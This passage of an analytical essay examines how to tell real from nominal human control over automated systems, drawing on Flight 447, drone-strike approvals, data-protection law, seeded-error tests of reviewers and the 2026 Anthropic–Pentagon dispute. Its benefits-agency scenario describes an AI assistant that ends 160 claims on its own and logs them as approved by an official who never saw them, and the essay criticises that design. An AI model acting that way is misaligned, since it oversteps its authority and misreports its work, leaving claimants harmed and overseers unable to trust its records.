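One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without their readings the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft without its automatic protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although a stalling aircraft needs its nose down to recover. The other tried to push it down, but neither could feel the other's movements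 through the Airbus controls.

The stall warning then became misleading. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators found a combination of causes, including the pilots' training and responses and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that an autopilot counts as working correctly under the certification rules if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the human was the only part of the system that could have failed.

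The pilots had some control. Elish accepts that they had enough information to react, and the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the handover, so they could have recovered. They had more control than an officer whose refusal would have no effect.

French courts have since taken a very different view of who was to blame. In 2023 a lower court cleared Air France and Airbus, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The trade publication Airways says the court thought the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing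 sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reports.

The conviction supports Elish's view that the early coverage blamed the pilots too much. It also shows that blame is poor evidence of who was in control, because over 17 years the blame moved from the pilots to two companies, while what the pilots could have done that night stayed the same.

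### Two identical signatures

Suppose two officers, Captain Lind and Captain Moreau, each sign a form that reads "I have reviewed this target and authorise the attack". Each form shows a name, a rank, a target number and the time of the signature.

Lind received the file 40 minutes before launch, with a satellite image from that morning. The drone stays on the ground until Lind signs. Lind turned down three targets last month, and nobody complained. Moreau received a similar file 90 seconds before launch, with an image two years old. The software launches Moreau's drone at the set time whether or not Moreau signs, and only logs a missing signature.

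Both drones hit warehouses where families were sheltering. Lind's image showed washing lines in the yard, which Lind overlooked, while Moreau's showed an empty yard. Lind could have prevented the attack and Moreau could not, yet their forms make them equally responsible.

If an army requires a signature for every attack, an inspector who reads only the forms can't tell whether an officer's control was real or nominal, because the form will be signed either way. An inspector who thought beforehand that 70% of the army's approvals were real should still think so after finding a signature on every form. The inspector would learn more from a missing signature, which would show that the army's procedure had failed.

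A competent court would look beyond the form and probably treat the two officers differently. It would have to ask how long each officer had, what each could see and what would have happened if either had refused. It would then use these answers about time, information and intervention to decide whom to hold accountable.

Adding more signatures doesn't help much either. The army could have Moreau's colonel countersign the form, and the drone would still launch as scheduled. According to a United Nations transcript of the September debate, Bangladesh warned against letting human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", which describes both signatures.

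### Does the prospect of blame make people more careful?

Accountability might still help in advance, because people who know they will have to answer for a decision have a reason to demand time and information before they sign. On this view, Moreau would have complained about the 90 seconds long before the attack, and the army would have had to change the procedure or find someone willing to sign without checking.

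This is plausible for people with bargaining power. An American aviation rule that Elish quotes gives the pilot in command direct responsibility for an aircraft and "final authority" over it, so the pilot can refuse to take off. If Moreau's superiors can replace an officer who objects, the same responsibility gives Moreau a motive to complain but no way to change anything.

The research that Elish reviews gives reasons to doubt that accountability shows control, even for pilots. Their awareness generally falls as automation increases, their skills deteriorate when machines take over, and people are bad at taking control suddenly in an emergency. The rule has made American pilots answerable for decades without removing these problems. This research doesn't compare accountable people with unaccountable ones, so it can't show that accountability has no effect. But the pilots of Flight 447 had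 a stronger incentive than any court could provide, because their own lives were at stake, and that incentive couldn't make up for practice they had never had.

There is some evidence that blame can lead to better control later. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir denied responsibility but still added features to Maven that flag inconsistent intelligence, probably partly because of public scrutiny. Crootof's argument that liability would deter states from overusing autonomous weapons rests mainly on the economic theory of accidents. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, but Crootof gives no measurement of whether such payments made later attacks more careful.

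Any deterrent also depends on how likely investigators are to trace a mistake to the person who made it. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 targets, of which 20 are civilian. If the army investigates one in ten of those 20 strikes and can trace half of those to the reviewer, the reviewer should expect to answer for one approval. If it investigates all 20 and keeps complete records, the reviewer should expect to answer for 20. A superior who wants more targets can complain to the reviewer the same day.

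The size of the penalty matters too. The appeals court fined Air France and Airbus the maximum of €225,000 each, or about €2,000 per death combined. The damage to their reputations may cost them far more, but an airline would hardly pay for extra training just to avoid fines that small.

Accountability can also make people less careful about civilians. An air defence crew may have to answer for a missile they let through as well as for a friendly aircraft they shoot down. If crews trained to engage early, like the Patriot crews of 2003, also learn that hesitation is more likely to be punished than a mistaken shot, they will probably fire even earlier.

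### What accountability adds to the other criteria

Lind had enough time, a current image and the power to refuse, but still missed the washing lines. Time, information and the power to intervene give a person the opportunity to control an attack, but don't ensure that they take it. Accountability gives them a reason to take it, and investigators can find out whether they did.

Investigations also help the next reviewer. If the army learns that Lind overlooked washing lines, it can train others to look for them. That works only if staff can report mistakes without expecting the nearest person to take all the blame. Crootof's strict liability would help, since the families could receive compensation without anyone proving that Lind was careless.

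In Moreau's case, an inquiry should start with the people who set the launch timer and supplied a two-year-old image, because they could have changed the outcome. Punishing Moreau would leave the same timer in place for the next person who signs.

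## How can an outsider check that a human role is real?

The best available check is to plant known faults among the items a person reviews and count how many the person stops. Most official checks rely on things that are easier to inspect, such as a weapon's design, a signed record or a job description. These can show that a person could not have exercised control, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone did.

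### What a weapon review can find

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the GGE by the British organisation named after that article, proposed using these national reviews to assess human control.

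Reviewers would ask which unintended objects also fit the weapon's target profile. They would also ask whether a commander can limit where and how long the weapon operates enough to judge each use of force, what information the weapon sends after launch, and whether the commander can then switch it off or change its instructions. The answers affect each other, since a weapon with a broad target profile must be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time.

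In such a review of the drone that hunts lorries, the reviewers would find that its sensors confuse military lorries with a civilian model. They could then limit their approval to five-minute searches of small areas. But they could not foresee that a commander would one day launch 150 of those searches in a row without looking at the area again.

A review also goes out of date when the system changes. An army might get approval for an armed drone under direct human control and later connect it to a separate computer that chooses the targets. Article 36 would treat the combination as a new system and require another review, even though the drone itself had not changed.

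Article 36 admits that its questions don't clearly separate sufficient from insufficient control. It also points out that reviewers apply existing legal obligations, so they have no basis for asking these questions without a specific duty to ensure human control. The GGE's September 2026 report is not a treaty and doesn't create that duty.

The larger difficulty for an outsider is that the state that wants the weapon also reviews it, and the Protocol doesn't require it to publish the result. Boulanin writes in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that these reviews take significant technical and financial resources, which gives states a strong reason to share information. A state that can't afford its own tests may have to rely on the seller's.

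### Sealed records of each attack

An inspector can't prove that a drone's software has no autonomous mode. States would refuse such an intrusive inspection, and an army could install the mode afterwards. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 working paper for ICRAC, Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking individual attacks after they happen.

The operator's console would save the images and data on the screen, the commands it received, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon wouldn't work without physical keys containing the operator's and commander's identity codes, and both people would be accountable for their keys. When the operator ordered an attack, a computer would calculate a hash of the record, which is a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone changed even one bit of it. A "glass box", with hardware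 and software open to inspection, would store the hash and the time.

The state would keep the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. A second glass box, on the weapon, would log when the weapon fired and receive the code from the console.

If someone later suspected the weapon had acted alone, the state could produce the record, and the inspectors could check it against their hash. A match would prove nobody had changed the record since the box sealed it. The two time stamps would show whether the command came before the shot, and a shot with no earlier command would be strong evidence against the state.

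Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove which person gave a command. A colleague could borrow the key, for instance. The seal would also protect a staged record just as well as an honest one.

A record of what happened can't show what would have happened if the person had refused. In Captain Moreau's case, the sealed record would expose the 90 seconds and the two-year-old image, far more than the signed form did. But it would still show a command followed by a launch, just as it would for Captain Lind, whose drone really was waiting for the command. Inspectors could discover that a timer would have launched Moreau's drone anyway only by finding the record of a launch that nobody had signed for, or by testing the system themselves.

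### What civilian law asks for

Data protection authorities had to write a test for real human involvement because companies have a reason to fake it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars organisations from letting a computer alone make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. A bank can avoid that rule by adding an employee to the decision process.

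*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines warning that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), quotes the guidelines' criteria for the overseer, who needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The consultation paper acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes the intervention meaningful.

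The United Kingdom has put the idea into law. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers may specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement, if Parliament approves. The same section requires much less of the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Giving an officer a veto button would meet that test even if the officer never looked at the screen, but that arrangement shouldn't count as meaningful involvement under the general rule.

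Draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more specific. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
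- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either, because the designers finish long before the system makes a decision about a real applicant. Israel, by contrast, told the GGE that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design.

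These criteria cover information and intervention well but set no minimum review time. The ICO's audit guide *Human review* says only that reviewers should have "a manageable caseload" and enough time for their tasks.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the regulator questioned about recruitment software believed their hiring managers made the decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software often did. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review all of them, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one.

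The same manager can therefore have a real role in one decision and a nominal role in the next. An inspector who examined only the files of successful candidates would find careful human review every time, so the inspector has to sample the rejections too. A log of which applications the manager opened would help more than the training manual.

### Duties that stop at the design

The EU's AI Act instead puts much of the burden on the companies that supply high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and decide not to use the system or its output in a particular case.

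Checking the product resembles a weapon review, because a product can make oversight possible for someone who does none of it. A supplier can prove that the screen shows a warning about automation bias, but not that anyone heeds it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard the Act's awareness requirement is to enforce and argues that the focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

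Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules a few days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

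Most such rules assume that a person with the right powers and training can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people often can't perform the oversight that the policies assign to them. The policies can then do harm, because a faulty algorithm looks safe once a human is supervising it, and the agency and the vendor can blame the supervisor, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

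Green did not test the 41 arrangements individually, so some of them may work. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and submit its case to public review before adopting the algorithm. The proposal leaves open what that evidence should be.

### Why approval rates mislead

The easiest measure to try is the approval rate, the share of the machine's proposals that the person accepts. A very high rate, like an unused veto, may only mean that the machine is rarely wrong. Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are faulty.

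| Reviewer | Faulty proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Careful but fallible | 8 | 2 | 99% |
| Rejects ten at random | 0.1 on average | 9.9 on average | 99% |

The third reviewer could also easily satisfy a rule that required a minimum number of rejections, without reading anything.

A low approval rate is ambiguous too. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) notes that if human reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the automated system may have a problem. The rate therefore depends on both the system and the reviewer, and an outsider can separate their effects only by finding out which proposals were faulty. The ICO also asks for a log of the reasons for each rejection, which helps an inspector check whether those reasons were good.

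Published figures for a coding agent show the same difficulty. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software and can ask its user for permission before it executes a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic suspects that many users click through the requests by reflex, but accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Either explanation fits the 97%. The contrast with plans doesn't show which is right, because a user may reject a safe plan just to have the software built differently, but seldom has a reason to object to a command that lists files.

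To find out, the company had a research vendor give each of 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in a test environment. During the task, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the request.

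An outsider learns far more from that result than from the 97%. Testers did somewhat better than chance, since ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests, but the approval step still let through more than six in seven dangerous commands. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests.

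These figures call for some caution, partly because Anthropic published them to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the requests and that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures the group and can't distinguish a tester who normally catches nine in ten but missed this one from a tester who never reads anything.

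### Planting enough faults to judge one reviewer

This kind of check is called a seeded-error test, and it takes several planted faults per person to judge an individual. Suppose an inspector plants 30 faults in each of two reviewers' files. The last column gives the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with each result, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

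| Reviewer | Faults caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 30 | 10% | about 3% to 26% |
| B | 24 of 30 | 80% | about 63% to 90% |

The intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. If the next 1,000 files contain 20 real faults that are as hard to spot as the planted ones, we would expect A to stop about two of them and B about 16. A reviewer who caught four out of only five planted faults would also score 80%, but the interval would run from about 38% to 96%, which covers both poor and excellent reviewers.

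The inspector also has to count how many faultless files each reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejected every file would catch all 30 faults, and one who rejected 80% of the files at random would probably catch about as many as B. B's 24 catches are impressive only if B also approves nearly all the faultless files.

A's score doesn't prove that A is careless. Perhaps A has only 20 seconds per file, or the files lack the evidence that would reveal the fault. The inspector can test this by giving A more time or a current satellite image for half of the planted files. If A then catches most of the faults in that half, the organisation should change the procedure instead of replacing A.

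The inspector should also check whether the action stops when a reviewer rejects a planted file. In an exercise with a dummy target, Moreau's refusal would have exposed the launch timer at once, which sealed signatures could not do.

### Thirty years of fake bombs? Airports as a precedent

Airports have run a test like this since the 1990s. Real bombs and guns rarely appear in passengers' bags, and people searching for something very rare tend to miss it. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards whether the response was right, and the airport records the share of fake threats each screener finds.

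Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that EU regulation requires screeners at many airports who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the fake threats.

Some of the fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After the researchers corrected for how they had sampled the images, 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem was much worse for loose items in trays than for bags, where only 8% of the images were unrealistic.

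A screener who learns to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding bombs. The effect at this airport was probably limited, because even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. The raters also knew that every image contained a fake, so they may have noticed flaws that a busy screener would miss.

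### What the test costs and what it can miss

If a reviewer checks 30 files a day for 15 minutes each, planting one file a day adds up to 30 planted files in six working weeks. The reviewer spends seven and a half hours on them in total. Producing them may well take longer, because each has to look ordinary and contain a fault that a competent person could find.

Planting faults also changes the behaviour that the test measures. If 1% of the real files are faulty, this reviewer meets about nine real faults and 30 planted ones in those six weeks. Faults are then much more common, which should make the reviewer more alert. Airports welcome this effect and keep inserting fake threats. But an organisation that plants faults for six weeks and then stops can't assume that the catch rate will last.

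Reviewers can know that the test exists. Screeners know that some threats are fake, but they shouldn't be able to tell which. Reviewers can still learn a pattern if the planted file always arrives in the morning or always has the same kind of mistake, so the inspector has to vary the timing and the kind of mistake.

An employer that tests its reviewers only with glaring errors will get excellent scores, so an outside inspector should choose the errors or draw them from real failures. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to ensure that human review is meaningful, but it doesn't require this or specify who should design the test.

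For military targets, the inspector would have to run an exercise or add a second barrier that removes every planted target before anyone can attack it. An exercise is safer but less realistic, and crews may behave differently when they know nobody can die.

The hardest faults to plant are the ones nobody has thought of. An inspector in 2025 could have given targeting staff files with mismatched coordinates or contradictory labels, and the staff might have caught them all. None of those files would have tested for the mistake at Minab, where the label and the old photograph agreed but were both wrong. To test for that, the inspector would have had to plant an internally consistent but outdated file on a building that had since become a school, and see whether anyone checked sources outside the file.

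## Which criteria tell real from nominal oversight in an AI's answer?

Intervention is the criterion that best separates real from nominal oversight, especially what happens when the overseer does nothing. Information is the next most useful, followed by time and then accountability. An inspector can check part of this by reading the AI's answer, but the rest depends on the office that receives it.

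Suppose a benefits agency asks an AI assistant to review 600 claims and end the ineligible ones. One official has two hours to oversee the work. The assistant finds that 440 claims are plainly eligible and 100 are plainly ineligible. The other 60 are hard because a document is missing or the rules can be read either way, and the assistant leans towards ending them. It could handle the 160 claims it would end in three ways.

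- Done: the assistant ends all 160 claims and records in the log that the official approved them.
- Countdown: the assistant lists the 160 claims above an "approve all" button, and ends them if the official hasn't replied within an hour.
- Pending: the agency keeps paying all 160 claims until the official decides each one. The assistant sets out the evidence and its doubts about each, and for 30 days the official can restore any claim they end, with back pay.

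The assistant's view of the claims is the same in all three replies. Only the official's role differs.

### How far two hours go

Two hours allows 12 seconds for each of the 600 claims, enough to read a name and a reason code. Reading only the 60 hard claims and a random tenth of the other 540 would reduce the total to 114, but still leave only 63 seconds for each.

| What the official reads | Claims | Time for each in two hours | Total time at five minutes each |
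|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 12 seconds | 50 hours |
| Hard claims and a tenth of the rest | 114 | 63 seconds | 9.5 hours |
| Every proposed termination | 160 | 45 seconds | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Hard claims only | 60 | 2 minutes | 5 hours |

Even if the agency finds the 9.5 hours, nobody reads the other 486 claims. About 396 of them would still be paid, but about 90 people would lose their benefit. Only limits that the agency set in advance protect these people, much as limits on search area and time protect civilians from an unsupervised weapon. The agency could forbid the assistant from ending any unread claim, or let it do so only on grounds that a second source confirms, such as a death certificate. It could also require four weeks' notice before a payment stops.

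The sample offers less protection than it seems to. If 5 of the 100 plain terminations are wrong, a random ten will include none of them about 58% of the time. The official could then read all ten carefully, find nothing wrong and approve the other 90, including all five mistakes. Sampling is better at exposing an assistant that is often wrong. If 30 of the 100 were wrong, a sample of ten would miss them all only about 2% of the time.

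The official should therefore start with the 160 proposed terminations, because those claimants have the most to lose. A sample of the 440 eligible claims can wait because it would mainly catch overpayments.

### Applying the four criteria

Done gives the official no time before the claims end. Countdown gives an hour, or 22.5 seconds for each of the 160 claims. If the official spends the first 40 minutes on the phone, 7.5 seconds per claim remain. Pending sets no deadline, so a shortage of time delays terminations instead of causing them. It would be little better if the official had to finish the same day.

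That delay costs money. At five minutes a claim, the official checks 24 in a two-hour session, so the 160 take seven sessions. With one session every weekday from Monday and an average claim of £100 a week, the agency pays out about £7,700 in the meantime, assuming all 160 are ineligible. An agency that can't accept this cost can assign more staff. With Countdown, the agency would save the money by ending claims that nobody had checked.

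Done gives the official the number of claims it ended, and Countdown adds names and reasons. Pending gives much more information, but it can still mislead. Suppose the assistant proposes to end a claim because the payroll database shows earnings above the limit, but the entry belongs to someone else whose reference number a clerk mistyped. The reason code and the assistant's summary repeat the mistake, so the official needs independent evidence, such as bank statements with no wages on them.

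If every claim carries the same advice to verify the facts, the official can't tell which ones need attention. Pending is useful partly because it separates the 60 hard claims from the 100 plain ones. For the hard claims, the assistant could also withhold its recommendation until the official has answered. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, hurried people who answered first followed bad advice less often than those who saw the advice first.

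The three replies give the official different powers to intervene. With Done, the official can only try to undo the termination. With Countdown, the official can stop a termination, but it goes ahead if the official does nothing, as in Patriot's automatic mode. With Pending, a claim ends only if the official acts. A reply can meet two of the five conditions for stopping an action, by providing a channel for refusing and a safe state to fall back to. The official's authority, the timing of the payment run and the consequences of refusing all depend on the agency.

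The default should be whatever does least harm to the person concerned if nobody ever looks at the case, and that isn't always waiting. If the assistant were reviewing new applications, leaving them pending would mean that people in need got no money, so an interim payment might be safer.

The option to reverse a decision also needs careful assessment, because a reversal can come too late to prevent harm. If the official ends a claim on Monday and the next payment is due on Friday, restoring the claim by Thursday costs the claimant nothing. If the official restores it three weeks later, the claimant gets the money back but may have lost their flat. Notice before a payment stops therefore protects people better than a long period for undoing mistakes.

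Done produces the neatest record, with the official's name beside 160 decisions they never saw. Countdown might record "no objection received". Pending could record which files the official opened and for how long. All three records name the same official, so the name doesn't help tell them apart.

### What the reply shows and what only the office can show

An inspector can reject Done and Countdown from the text of the replies alone, provided they accurately describe what the assistant did. Pending reads as acceptable, but the inspector can't approve it from the text alone, because every feature that makes it better is easy to fake.

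| Feature | Where to check it | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | The reply, then a trial in which nobody responds | The assistant waits, but the payment system closes unresolved claims at the end of the month |
| Evidence and doubts | The reply, compared with the original files | The assistant leaves out a doctor's letter, or attaches the same doubts to every claim |
| Reversibility | The reply, then a trial reversal | The "undo" button restores the record but not the payment |
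| Workload | Staff rotas and the number of claims | The rota shows two free hours, but the official is also answering the phone |
| Authority | A trial refusal, and the treatment of officials who have refused before | A refusal needs a written justification and an approval needs one click |
| Attention | A seeded-error test | The employer plants only glaring errors |

The first three features are at least partly visible in the text. They are also the easiest for a developer to train into an assistant without improving anyone's control.

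Workload, authority and attention depend on the office, and a safe default can't make up for problems with them. Most testers of Anthropic's coding agent approved the dangerous command, although it couldn't run without their approval. An official with 160 pending claims and an impatient manager could do the same. Leaving out the "approve all" button helps a little, but the official can still approve each claim without reading it.

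### Ranking the criteria

A criterion works well if it gives different results for real and nominal control, and an outsider can easily see the difference.

| Rank | Criterion | What failure shows | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intervention | The official could not have changed the outcome, or silence would have approved it | An official who noticed a mistake could have stopped it |
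| 2 | Information | Even a careful official would have approved some of the errors | A careful official had a chance to catch them |
| 3 | Time | Nobody could have read the evidence | The official may have read it |
| 4 | Accountability | Nobody has to explain the decision | Somebody has to explain it, whether or not they controlled it |

The first criterion is whether the official can intervene, because the others don't matter if they can't. An official with a week to think and a perfect file has no control if claims end whatever they decide. Intervention is also easy to check. An inspector can learn most of what they need by having the official refuse one trial case and leave another unanswered.

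Information ranks above time because extra time is of little use to someone reading an internally consistent file, and approval time is strong evidence only when it is too short for a real review. There is still a case for ranking time first, because approval times are easy to log and the 20-second approvals in the Lavender case were the first sign of the problem.

The order of the criteria changes once an inspector has ruled out replies like Done and Countdown. If all the offices in a group leave terminations pending, the default no longer distinguishes them. The inspector then learns most from the information officials receive and from a seeded-error test that shows whether they use it.

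The checklist below is this reference's own inference from the weapons debate and the experiments on human review. Nobody has tested it.

To check in the reply:

- If nobody responds, does anyone lose something they can't easily get back?
- Can the official tell which cases a person will decide and which nobody will read?
- Does each proposed action come with its evidence, the source of that evidence, and whatever might contradict it?
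- How long can the official reverse the action before the person affected suffers a loss?

To check in the office:

- How many minutes does the official have for each case, and how many does a careful colleague need?
- If the official refuses a test case, does the action actually stop?
- What has happened to officials who refused often?
- How many planted errors does the official catch, and how many sound cases do they wrongly reject?

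A bad answer to the first question is enough to reject the reply. Good answers to the first four justify a visit to the office. For the last question, an inspector has to decide what catch rate is good enough, and neither the weapons debate nor data protection law gives a figure.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Weapons doctrine assumes a discrete attack. States argue about where one attack ends and the next begins, but an attack eventually causes an explosion that an investigator can work backwards from. A termination is also a discrete event, with a date and a victim, but much of an assistant's work doesn't consist of such events. If the agency asks for a guidance note on who belongs to a claimant's household, the assistant has no termination to leave pending. One sentence in the note could decide thousands of claims over the next five years, and the officials who apply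 it may never learn that an AI wrote it. The agency can have someone approve the note, but that person can't foresee all the families it will affect.

The doctrine also assumes a state with a chain of command. The law of war binds an army whether or not its commanders welcome supervision, and superiors have a duty to enforce it. An AI assistant takes its instructions from a user, who may want no oversight. The agency's manager might prefer Done because it is quick and puts the official's name in the log. The claimants, who would want Pending, take no part in the conversation.

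Data protection law offers them some help where it applies. Otherwise, their protection may depend on the assistant's supplier, which can make human control a condition of using its product, though the customer can reject that condition.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That happened in 2026, in a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for the Pentagon's use had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company until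 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The company's chief executive publicly refused on the 26th. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets automatically and "take humans out of the loop entirely". He did not oppose such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run them and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet.

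This definition is a weak standard for human control, because even the person at the fire button would keep a weapon from counting as fully autonomous. The statement calls for "proper oversight" but doesn't explain what that would involve.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced the supply-chain label. Formal notice followed on 4 March, and that morning the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

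The accusation of a veto deserves a serious answer, because a private company that could stop a military operation would hold a lot of power and answer to no voters. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's negotiator also said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for any exception to the limits. A commander waiting for the company's answer would have had the same problem as an air defence crew waiting for headquarters.

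But the District Court found that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means, see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a deployed model. It therefore had a condition that the customer knew about in advance and could plan around or decline, rather than a veto that worked as a stop control. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

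On 27 August the District Court ruled that the government's measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked. The majority left it to the president and Hegseth to weigh the risks.

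On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools without waiting for the outcome. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a fast-tracked migration in September, and the Pentagon had stopped using the tools by 5 October, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the change took longer than planned because so many systems contained Claude, and that the Pentagon has expanded its work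 with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

According to Scientific American, OpenAI had announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and added guardrails on surveillance after a backlash. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the clause on weapons. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", the system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own.

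The customer's own rules therefore decide how much this clause forbids. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for human judgment, which a lawyer could distinguish from human control. OpenAI claims that the contract locks in the present law, but *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and long-standing American contract law that it apparently does not.

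OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, keeps them off devices in the field, and says that its own software lets it verify that nobody crosses the agreed limits. This gives it some means of checking compliance with its clause, which Anthropic lacked, though Anthropic's clause was stricter. Neither clause specifies what the human in control must know or be able to stop.

The manager of the benefits agency could make the same choice as the Pentagon. If one supplier's assistant always leaves terminations pending, the manager can buy another whose contract requires human approval only where the law does. Switching may be slow and expensive, as it was for the Pentagon, which took more than seven months. But a supplier's condition protects claimants only while the customer accepts it. To protect claimants whichever supplier the agency uses, the law would have to impose the condition on all suppliers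 or on the agency itself.

### Good decisions that add up badly

Suppose the agency accepts Pending and the official reads all 160 files carefully. The official then has real control over each termination, but people in general may still have less control over the benefits system than before.

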